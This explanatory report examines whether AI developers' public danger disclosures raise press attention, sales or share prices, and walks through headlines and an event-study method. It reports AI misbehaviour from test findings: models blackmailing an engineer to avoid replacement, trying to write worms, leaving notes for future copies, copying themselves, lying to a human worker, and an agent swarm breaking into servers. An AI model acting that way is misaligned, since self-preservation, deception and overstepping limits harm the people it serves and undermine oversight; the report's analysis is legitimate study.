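# How investors, customers and the press respond when AI developers disclose dangers

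## The claim that danger findings sell, and what would count as evidence

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and several publish what they find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that one model escaped a sealed test environment and another tried to blackmail an engineer in a staged scenario. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also issued warnings.

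Critics explain this candour as marketing. They argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and that customers and investors pay for power. The marketing claim is that danger disclosures (any public statements by a developer that its models are or may become dangerous) raise demand for the developer's products or shares. People usually assert it in a sentence, sometimes as a joke, and rarely attach a number to it. But it concerns things one can observe, namely headlines, share prices, valuations and sales.

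### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish most of the findings in a system card, a report released with a model that gives its capabilities, test results and risks. An older and shorter form, the model card, covers a model's purpose, limitations, training data and performance. When Claude 2 was its newest model, Anthropic promised in *Model reporting and information sharing* to publish a model card with every future release. Samadi, in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces the name "system card" to Meta, which used it in 2022 for public explanations of products such as Instagram's feed ranking because it reasoned that a model card doesn't cover the whole system around a model.

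The documents have grown much longer since. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, with a 244-page system card. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) worked through the card and a 59-page companion, the Alignment Risk Update. The companion covers the chance that the model would act against its makers' wishes. A risk report, unlike a system card, is a periodic assessment of the danger from all of a developer's models, whether or not the developer is launching one.

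Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gives two reasons for disclosing dangers: policymakers need evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted, and the public needs the information. Disclosure was voluntary at the time, and Anthropic wanted it required by law so that no developer could withdraw the documents later, as models became more powerful. Businesses that build on a model also need to know where it fails, as *System cards go hard*, a blog post by the software vendor Promptfoo, points out. A developer that doesn't disclose a fault also risks someone else finding it.

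### Who makes the marketing claim

In his Money Stuff newsletter of 30 September 2024, Matt Levine wrote that nobody had ever been better at "business negging" than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. (Negging is slang for the belittling remarks some men make to get a woman interested.) Levine wrote that Altman got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation "in part" by going around announcing that nobody should let the company build its product, because the product would destroy humanity. Levine was at least half joking, and he didn't say how large a part the warnings played.

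By April 2026 Altman was making the accusation himself, about a competitor. Anthropic had just put Mythos Preview on restricted release, giving the model only to chosen customers because of its dangers. Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing" that month in *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Core Memory in which he and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman discussed Anthropic and Mythos, among other subjects.

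Columnists made the same argument at about the same time. Thomas Germain took it up for the BBC, and Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and said it had worked brilliantly. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he traces to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous. Several people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic. Marcus adds that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after the Mythos warnings, which is the closest this literature comes to a prediction that can be checked.

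Other critics think the warnings are aimed at governments. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company that is supposed to be subject to it, and Sacks thought the resulting state laws were harming startups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic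 of "regulatory capture"*.

Sacks thinks fear brings on regulation, but other critics of the industry see the opposite effect. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, holds that executives' talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for "more research" instead of contesting the evidence against smoking. Tobacco firms manufactured doubt about an existing harm, whereas AI firms, he argues, flood the debate with harms that may come. Both sides could be right about different laws, but neither addresses whether anyone buys more of the product as a result. Lobbying therefore falls outside the marketing claim as defined above, though people often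 confuse the two.

The commercial versions of the claim share a mechanism, which Clark's essay illustrates. In a passage that Ingram quotes at length in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, Clark describes building systems that nobody fully understands and that show more and more signs of awareness that they are things. He also says there that each larger system tests as "much more capable at things which are economically useful". The same passage could therefore support both a regulator's concerns and a sales director's pitch.

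### The reply, and the answer to the reply

Mythos Preview is an awkward case for the view that AI developers issue warnings to sell products, because Anthropic declined to sell it to nearly everybody. Twelve large technology and finance companies got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Ingram notes that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the whole effort. Anthropic's run rate (recent monthly revenue multiplied up to a year) had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion about three months later, which Wiblin takes as a measure of how useful its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had become. Mythos was a much bigger improvement than usual, so he reasons that selling it would probably have pushed the run rate into the hundreds of billions, and that Anthropic decided the risk was not worth it.

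The "hundreds of billions" is a guess with no calculation to support it. Marcus complained that after two months Anthropic added some guardrails and opened the model to anyone willing to pay, so the revenue was delayed rather than lost for good. If Mythos had doubled a $30 billion run rate overnight, the two-month delay would have cost about $5 billion. If it had lifted the rate to $200 billion, the delay would have cost about $28 billion. Where the true cost falls in that range depends on how many people would have bought the model in April, and at what price.

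Sceptics argue that Mythos may not have been ready to sell. If it was unfinished, or so expensive to run that customers would have rejected the price, Anthropic gave up little by withholding it and gained a good deal by describing it, especially with a stock market listing ahead. The restricted release is partial evidence against this, since about fifty organisations had access to a working model. But serving fifty chosen partners on free credits is very different from serving the whole market, and outsiders cannot see how much computing capacity Anthropic had to spare, so the withholding argument is weaker on this point than it first looks.

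A better argument for the companies is that they also disclose their own mistakes in these documents. Anthropic admitted in the Alignment Risk Update that a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that scored it in about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing well. Wiblin explains that specialists dread this because a model that loses marks for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make the reasoning useless for supervision. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the error, and disclosing it seems unlikely to have increased sales. A cynic could reply that admitting small faults makes the large boasts more believable. That may be true, but if both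 boasts and confessions count as advertising, no disclosure could be evidence against the theory that companies publish danger findings to sell their products.

The simplest reply is that the findings may be true. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the large labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future ones months in advance, so they often warn about progress nobody else can see. Such warnings would sound like hype even if they were honest. Wiblin reports that Altman said OpenAI was getting "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model. This is some evidence, since Altman had complained about fear-based marketing, but a competitor also has an interest in claiming that it has not fallen behind. Ingram adds that the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve would hardly have called an emergency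 meeting of bankers over nothing. The meeting shows only that they took the warning seriously, which good marketing would also achieve. Ingram also includes a counterexample from Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, who found dire warnings from 1995 about SATAN, a network-scanning tool whose release did none of the predicted damage.

Ingram concludes that Anthropic can oversell its models and still be right about the danger. These are compatible, since a warning's effect on sales doesn't establish whether it is true or sincere. Much of the public quarrel is over what Altman, Amodei and Clark privately think, which can't be inferred from share prices. The claim that danger findings sell is about what happens after a disclosure, whatever the motive.

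### Five kinds of danger disclosure

Talk of "danger findings" in general lumps together announcements that give a buyer quite different reasons to act.

- A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something harmful. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from beginning to end, a job that Wiblin says would take a human expert days. This is the most flattering sort of bad news, because the skill that breaks software is much the same as the skill that writes and repairs it. Some buyers will also want the model as protection against other people's models.
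- A misbehaviour finding is a test result showing that a model acted against its instructions or its users' interests. The system card for Claude Opus 4 contains a well-known one, which Promptfoo summarises: told that a replacement with different values was coming, the model was likelier than its predecessors to blackmail an engineer, though it tried ethical appeals first. A believer in the marketing claim will say that blackmail conveys cunning. A company thinking of giving the model access to its email may see only a liability.
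- A real incident happens outside the laboratory, to people who did not agree to take part. In a technical report of August 2026 OpenAI put a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, down to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* debated with Brockman whether OpenAI had taken security seriously beforehand. Customers can be expected to wonder too, and incidents bring lawyers and regulators as well.
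- A call to slow down is a developer's public argument that the industry, itself included, should go more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI both published papers of this sort within one fortnight in the early summer of 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Taken at its word, such a call means later products and less revenue, which should worry shareholders. Investors who don't expect anyone to slow down may hear only that progress is fast.
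- A risk factor is a warning to investors that securities law requires in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus is the example that matters here. Lawyers have every reason to list each conceivable hazard, since an omission invites lawsuits, so the presence of a risk on the list carries little news. If investors shrug at it, that says next to nothing about how they would take a surprise.

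Averaging over all five kinds of disclosure could easily produce a figure near zero even if capability findings raised demand and incidents lowered it. Critics tend to argue from capability findings, where their case is strongest, and then generalize to all disclosures.

### Five predictions and how each could fail

If the marketing claim is right, the following should hold.

1. Danger disclosures get wide press coverage, and the coverage leaves readers thinking that the model is powerful. The prediction fails if the press mostly ignores them, or if the stories mainly convey a careless company or a product nobody should trust. It is also in trouble if launches with no alarming content get the same attention.

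2. The developer and its backers gain. Until a developer lists its own shares, the nearest public measure is the share price of listed companies that own part of it, as Amazon does of Anthropic and Microsoft of OpenAI. Those shares would have to beat the market around the disclosure, and do so over a run of disclosures, since one good day proves little. No movement, or a fall, counts against the claim. Falls in other companies' shares, such as the cybersecurity firms that drew attention after the reports about Mythos, are a separate matter: they suggest that investors believed the finding and expected someone to lose by it, which does not yet put money in the developer's pocket.

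3. Investors value the developer more highly than its revenue explains. The figure to watch is the valuation multiple, a company's valuation divided by its run rate. If valuation and run rate both triple, the multiple stays where it was and sales alone account for the rise, so the leap that Marcus describes needs this check before it counts for anything. A multiple that stays flat or drops between a funding round before the disclosure and one after it would refute the prediction for that case.

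4. Customer numbers or revenue grow faster after a disclosure than before it. For Anthropic the bar is very high. The news round-up *AI #163* gives a run rate of $9 billion at the start of 2026, $19 billion at the end of February and then $30 billion, a figure that became public the day before the Mythos announcement. That is growth of nearly 50% a month. At the same pace $30 billion turns into $100 billion in another three months, with no help from Mythos at all, so even an enormous rise after April would not by itself support the claim. Growth that merely kept its pace, or slowed, would undercut it. But no company grows by half every month for long, and some slowing was due in any case, which makes a comparison with similar developers over the same months more informative than Anthropic's own past.

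5. Developers that disclose little get less of all this. Testing it takes a measure of disclosure, and there is a partial one in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from a university centre that scores developers item by item and takes much of its evidence about Anthropic from the Claude 4 system card. It rewards openness in general, though. Anthropic earns a point there for explaining how it acquired its training data, which has nothing to do with danger. The prediction fails if quiet developers with equally strong models win as much coverage, funding and custom. "Equally strong" is the hard part, because there are only a handful of leading developers and those with the strongest models also have the most alarming things to report.

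The difficulty with the last prediction also applies to the others. A better model produces both scarier test results and higher sales, and the sales would have come without the scare. Other events at the same time could also explain a reaction. Anthropic's revenue figure and the Mythos announcement came out on consecutive days. In the June fortnight that Stan describes, the two companies released new flagship models, offered developers free tools and filed confidential papers for stock market listings, all alongside their warnings. No one can tell from the timing alone which of these an investor was responding to.

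Misbehaviour findings and incidents are more useful for testing the claim that danger findings sell, although critics cite them less. Sabotaging research or breaking into a stranger's servers doesn't make a model better at its job. If demand rose after such news, and no new product went on sale that week, the marketing claim would be a fairly good explanation, and a better one than product quality.

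## What the press does with a danger finding

The marketing claim's prediction about press coverage is its easiest to check, because developers post their system cards online, where anyone can compare them with news stories. Two findings drew enough coverage for this comparison: the blackmail test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

### The blackmail test

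Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card that described a staged test. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it standing instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They also gave it access to company emails, which implied that the company would soon replace it with a newer model and that the engineer in charge was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to expose the engineer's affair if the replacement went ahead.

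Anthropic reported that Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of repeated runs of the same test, even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Earlier models blackmailed less often, though still in a noticeable share of runs.

The 84% figure came with two qualifications. Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means of saving itself, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers wrote a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Anthropic also described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. The two findings are consistent, since the 84% comes from a deliberately built scenario and "rare" describes the model's behaviour across all the testing, so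 readers need both to judge the model accurately.

Under the headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, the BBC's report included the forced choice, the preference for ethical routes, the word "rare" and Anthropic's conclusion that the behaviour was no major new risk, but not the 84% rate. Nolan's report for Fortune, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025), also explained the forced choice and called the test "highly contrived". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) left out both the forced choice and the rate. It said the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions" after starting with less drastic efforts. This seems to merge two different set-ups, since no less drastic effort could have worked in the blackmail scenario.

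Axios also cut short a quotation from the card about tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo had reported that an early version of Opus 4 tried to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Axios left out the end of the sentence, which said that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Anthropic had also cautioned that the early version was far too ready to obey harmful instructions, and that in most of the tests Apollo had told it to pursue some goal "at any cost". Nobody had repeated those tests on the version that went on sale.

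Other outlets left out more detail. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened with a model that can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Shibu's (2025) article for Entrepreneur, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, put the reader in the place of the fictional engineer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included in its headline the 84% rate and Apollo's verdict that the model deceived more than any other it had studied, but not the fact that Apollo had tested an early version. The trade site eWeek gave the instructions and the rate in the text of *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* was unusual in telling readers at the top that this was a test. Green Matters, an environmental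 news site working from the BBC's report, published *Routine Testing Reveals AI Will Resort to Blackmail When Threatened by Users*, a headline that called an elaborately staged test routine and replaced the fictional engineer with users.

### How the story aged

On 27 May Fortune ran a commentary that called the disclosure "transparent" and asked every developer for more disclosures like it. Its author had heard people call the findings "scary" and "crazy", and wondered whether the inevitable backlash would discourage other companies from being as open.

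In June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* acknowledged the attention that the blackmail detail had received and reported a wider experiment on 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave the models a goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the fictional company's new direction. They also closed off the alternatives more thoroughly, with emails implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 15%. With no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models didn't misbehave at all. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Fortune covered the study on 23 June and called the original test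 a "highly engineered experiment".

The follow-up study weakens the view that the blackmail story was an advertisement. An Anthropic researcher had posted at the launch that "it's not just Claude", as the BBC reported, and a month later the company published data showing this. Anthropic seems to have been trying to stop customers from concluding that only its model behaved this way. If it had thought the story was bringing in buyers, it would have had little reason to publicize the same behavior in competitors' models. However, the study did bring a second round of coverage, and Claude tied for the worst score.

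Open doubt about the framing came later still, in an August 2025 Ars Technica article, *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, which compared the set-up to teaching someone chess by showing them only checkmate positions. The story was still in the news in May 2026, when Anthropic attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (The Next Web, 2026). Palat's Gulf News report, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, kept close to that explanation. Siddell's GB News report, *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (2026), blamed "reading too much science fiction".

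Famous people can spread a finding as effectively as newspapers, and with fewer corrections. In a July 2025 lecture in London, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. He told Quanta Magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the claim to transcripts from Apollo Research, whose testers had ordered the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and given it an email explaining how it might copy itself.

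The same essay covers the best-known precedent. In 2023 OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-4 that the model had hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold this on television and in the New York Times as proof that AI can manipulate people. The transcripts show that the testers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it partway through that it couldn't solve captchas. OpenAI had left all of that out of the card. The model did come up with the lie about the impairment itself. Quanta Magazine later corrected its description of how the testers had intervened.

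### The alarm over Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the press a large number to report when it restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting them, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

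Thomas Friedman, a foreign affairs columnist at the New York Times, set aside the war with Iran to write about the announcement. He called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign". If it became widely available, he wrote, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. This went well beyond Anthropic's claim. A browser flaw alone does not give an attacker control of a power station, which typically has other defences. The emergency meeting of bankers gave the alarm official backing, which news editors treat as equivalent to a second source.

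Nearly three months passed before a headline questioned the blackmail test, but doubts about Mythos appeared within a day. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that the testers had turned off sandboxing, which keeps a compromised program from reaching the rest of the computer. He added that freely downloadable models could do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation", and that Mythos improved only incrementally on recent models. He felt "played", but still thought the demonstration proved that regulation and software security needed urgent work.

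The following week the computer scientist and technology writer Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that little of this was new. He pointed to a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, while its predecessor exploited almost none. GPT-4 hadn't had to find them itself, though. Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 unknown flaws before Mythos found thousands. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid progress but not a "nightmarish leap". He also cited researchers who had given the flaws that Anthropic advertised to small, cheap models. The head of Hugging Face reported that such models recovered much of the same analysis. The security expert Stanislav Fort tried eight on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it.

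Both results came from the same experiment. A reader commented under Newport's post that the head of Hugging Face had been describing the test run by Fort's company, Aisle. The reader also quoted Aisle's caveat that the small models were given the faulty function directly, often with hints, so their performance was an upper bound on what they could manage when searching a whole codebase unaided. Aisle maintained that a well-designed search system would narrow the problem down in the same way, but the reader doubted this because Aisle hadn't demonstrated it. Marcus had kept Aisle's caveat about the test when he mentioned a simplified preparation. Newport left it out of his post, much as Axios had left out the forced choice. He advised readers to discount companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had checked them, but he didn't apply that standard to the tests that supported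 his own view.

The benchmark results can also be read less dismissively. Opus 4.6 fell 33.4 points short of a perfect score and Mythos fell 16.9 short, so the new model roughly halved the shortfall. Newport's tally also leaves out the simulated attack on a corporate network that Mythos was the first model to complete. The jump from 500 flaws to thousands is harder to interpret, because the count depends partly on how long one searches. The sceptics were right that the ability had been growing for years and that Friedman overreached, but they didn't show that Mythos differed from Opus 4.6 only in its publicity.

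By the end of April the press was also covering the company's motives. In a BBC column, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), Thomas Germain set aside the doubts about Mythos and asked why companies talk this way. His main precedent, like Marcus's, was GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld and then released months later. Altman has since called the fears about it misplaced. GPT-2 shows that a developer can be wrong about a danger or exaggerate it, and that people remember the warning either way, but it has no bearing on whether Mythos can break into a browser. When Germain asked Anthropic for a response, a spokesperson sent him posts from other organisations as evidence of the model's hacking ability.

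Jim Naureckas, editor of the media watchdog FAIR, endorsed a 6 May article by Brian Phillips in The Ringer, which observed that Ford's chief executive doesn't give speeches about how much more lethal his new truck will make the roads. Phillips gives the critics' usual explanation and adds that a handy but buggy product is "not a trillion-dollar sales pitch". Naureckas accepts that talk of danger may make people wary of Anthropic, but thinks the company wants Mythos to seem like a huge deal. Neither writer offers evidence that any investor was persuaded.

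### Counting the coverage

No one seems to have published a count of how often the press covers system cards, or of which findings it picks from them. Studies of AI news in general are the nearest substitute. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms reported in 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the US articles, 37.3% covered social, economic and environmental harms and 31.1% covered malicious use. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems, the category nearest to a misbehaviour finding, appeared in 20.0%. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls and ends seven months before the Opus 4 card. Their companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same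 period. Existential risk ranked only fifth of its six categories, behind legal risks and harmful content.

According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American news narratives compared with those elsewhere. None of these studies links a particular disclosure to the amount of coverage it received, so any test of the marketing claim has to start from individual headlines.

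The table below sorts twelve headlines into danger, capability and doubt. A headline counts as danger if it refers to actual or possible harm or misbehaviour, as capability if it refers to what the model can do but mentions no harm, and as doubt if it questions the danger or the motives behind the warning. This is a convenience sample, coded once, with no second coder. The two Mythos headlines come from commentary or from another writer's quotation, so they can't represent the first day's news.

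| Outlet | Subject and date | Deciding words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Opus 4, May 2025 | "resorts to blackmail" | Danger |
| Fortune, by Nolan | Opus 4, May 2025 | "threatened to reveal engineer's affair" | Danger |
| Axios | Opus 4, May 2025 | "deceive and blackmail" | Danger |
| Fox Business | Opus 4, May 2025 | "resorts to blackmail" | Danger |
| Entrepreneur, by Shibu | Opus 4, May 2025 | "will likely blackmail you" | Danger |
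| PC Gamer | Opus 4, May 2025 | "84% of rollouts" | Danger |
| IBTimes UK | Opus 4, May 2025 | "threatened to expose engineers" | Danger |
| Ars Technica, *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* | Opus 4 and similar tests, August 2025 | "really trying" | Doubt |
| GB News, by Siddell | Opus 4, May 2026 | "turning evil" | Danger |
| Gulf News, by Palat | Opus 4, May 2026 | "blackmail threats" | Danger |
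| An outlet Newport quotes without naming it | Mythos, April 2026 | "nightmare waiting to happen" | Danger |
| BBC, by Germain | AI companies' warnings, including Mythos, April 2026 | "want you to be afraid" | Doubt |

Ten of the twelve headlines count as danger, two as doubt and none as capability. A looser rule might move Axios to capability, because its headline contains the phrase "shows ability". Of the nine danger headlines about Opus 4, only the one in IBTimes UK explicitly mentions a test. The lopsided result was likely because the stories were alarming. The missing test conditions are more informative, because each editor could have kept them by adding a word or two.

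### Whether alarm is what earns attention

The Opus 4 card allows a rough comparison because it also contained reassuring news. Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception, no sign that the model was strategically hiding its abilities, and no serious sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day and covered in the same document, appeared much better aligned, meaning that it kept closer to its developer's intentions and its users' interests. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 scored substantially better on major measures than any of the company's recent leading models. The BBC, Axios and Nolan all wrote about the card without mentioning how well Sonnet 4 had done. In the second half of its article, the BBC did report Anthropic's view that Opus 4 posed no major new risk.

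This comparison is within a single launch, so the developer, date and reporters are the same. It supports the view that alarming findings attract coverage, but Sonnet 4 was also the smaller and less newsworthy model.

But alarm doesn't explain why the press chose the blackmail test over other alarming findings. Anthropic had placed Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any previous Claude, and Axios reported that the reason was largely its potential to help people make nuclear and biological weapons. In one test of bioweapons planning, the model raised participants' success rate by a factor of 2.5, according to The Decoder. Early versions had readily helped to plan terrorist attacks when asked. These findings are worse by any ordinary standard than a threat to expose an invented affair, but none of the twelve headlines mentions them. One explanation may be that the blackmail test made a better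 story, with a villain, a victim and a secret. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not surprised by the media attention, called it one of the most entertaining details in the card. If this is right, a developer trying to advertise through danger findings would have less control over the result than the critics suppose, because editors choose the strongest story, which may make the product look bad.

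### A powerful product or an unsafe one

In the coverage of Mythos, Friedman and the sceptics argued about how powerful the model was, and hardly anyone suggested that a company using it to repair its own software would be harmed. The marketing claim predicts this kind of coverage, at least before sceptics respond.

Opus 4 is harder to judge. The headlines make the model sound more like a treacherous employee than a powerful tool, but the articles beneath them are more flattering. Axios opened with the model's coding skills and reported that Anthropic considered it "so powerful" that it needed the new safety level. Nolan interrupted the account of the blackmail with a subheading saying that Anthropic's two new models had outperformed OpenAI's, then gave the results of a software engineering test. Much of this praise would probably have appeared without the blackmail finding, because Anthropic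 published the card on the day it launched the product and reporters had to cover both.

"Danger" may also mean different things to different audiences. In the American part of their sample, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets reported safety failures mainly as a lack of competence, such as guardrails that anyone can break, while right-leaning outlets focused on abilities that might wipe out humankind. A simple count of articles about AI risk would therefore combine stories that describe a poor product with stories that describe a powerful one.

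Even a perfect count of headlines wouldn't show that anyone bought anything because of them. Most people who read about the affair in PC Gamer were never going to choose a supplier for a large company, and the people who do choose can try the model themselves. The attention might still bring in customers who had never heard of Claude, or frighten off a few who had. Sales records and experiments on readers can help show whether it did either.

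Competitors' behaviour is weak evidence against the idea that alarming system cards work as free advertising. By the spring of 2025, as Nolan noted, Google and OpenAI had both drawn criticism for system cards that were late or missing. They may have been in a hurry to release their models, since testing and writing take time, but a company that expected a card to help sell its product would have had a good reason to finish it by launch day.

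## How to tell whether an announcement moved a share price

Share prices move every day, mostly for reasons unconnected with any particular announcement, so a price change on the day a developer discloses a danger doesn't by itself show how investors responded. Economists therefore use an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement they would have expected without it.

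### The market model

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the method as expert witnesses use it in lawsuits over share prices. The economist starts with a stretch of ordinary trading before the announcement and fits a straight line to it:

R = a + b × M + e

R is the share's return on a given day, the percentage change in its price, and M is the return of a market index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's typical return on a day when the index doesn't move, usually close to zero. The slope b, which investors call beta, is how far the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%. The remainder, e, is the part of the day's return that the market doesn't explain. The trading period used to estimate a and b has to end before the event, or the event would distort the estimate of what is normal. For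 example, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) fits the line to the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each event.

The abnormal return is the actual return on the day of the announcement minus the return that the line predicts:

AR = R − (a + b × M)

News can leak early, and investors can take days to react to it, so economists often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. A window written (−1, +1) runs from the trading day before the event to the trading day after it. A longer window includes more of the reaction but also more unrelated news.

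An abnormal return means little until one knows how much the share usually strays from the line. Let s be the standard deviation of e, which measures the typical size of those daily departures. The test statistic for one day is

t = AR / s

and for a window of L days it is CAR / (s × √L). For the average of N separate events, the economist divides the average by the standard deviation across events over √N. By convention, a t beyond about 2 in either direction (1.96, to be exact) counts as significant, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in twenty. Share prices have more extreme days than this rule assumes, so a single result just past the line deserves some suspicion.

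### CrowdStrike on 27 March 2026

Eleven days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the press reported on a leaked draft about the model. That Friday afternoon, shares of CrowdStrike, which sells computer security software, were down 6% at $368.69, according to the market data site Barchart. The closing price may have differed.

The whole market was falling too. The S&P 500 closed down 108.31 points at 6,368.85, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026), which works out at −1.67%. For b, there is a published value of 1.07 in CapEdge's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Share Price*, but it comes from a data vendor, with no stated method, and dates from some weeks after the event. Both b = 1.07 and a = 0 are therefore assumptions here. They give

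AR = −6.0% − (0 + 1.07 × −1.67%) = −4.2%

The market accounts for 1.8 points of the fall, and 4.2 points, or 70% of it, remain. Other assumptions give smaller remainders:

| Index and assumed b | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, b = 1.07 | −1.8% | −4.2% |
| S&P 500, b = 1.5 | −2.5% | −3.5% |
| S&P 500, b = 2 | −3.3% | −2.7% |
| Nasdaq (−2.15%), b = 1.07 | −2.3% | −3.7% |

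So the market can't plausibly explain the whole fall, but ordinary variation is harder to rule out. Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026) puts the share's realised volatility over 20 days in March at 61.8% a year. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives 3.9% a day. The t-statistic is therefore −4.2 / 3.9, or only −1.1.

That test is too strict, because the 3.9% includes market-wide movements and the 20 days may include the day of the leak. Barchart counted 13 days in the past year on which CrowdStrike had moved by more than 5%, about one trading day in nineteen. If returns followed a bell curve, that would imply a daily standard deviation of about 2.6% and a t of −1.6. The abnormal return would pass the usual test only if s, with the market's influence removed, were below about 2.15%. It may have been, but we can't tell from the figures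 above.

Even so, the leak probably moved the share price. Zscaler and SentinelOne, two other security companies, each fell 5.6% in the same session, and random fluctuations in one company's price don't usually spread to its competitors.

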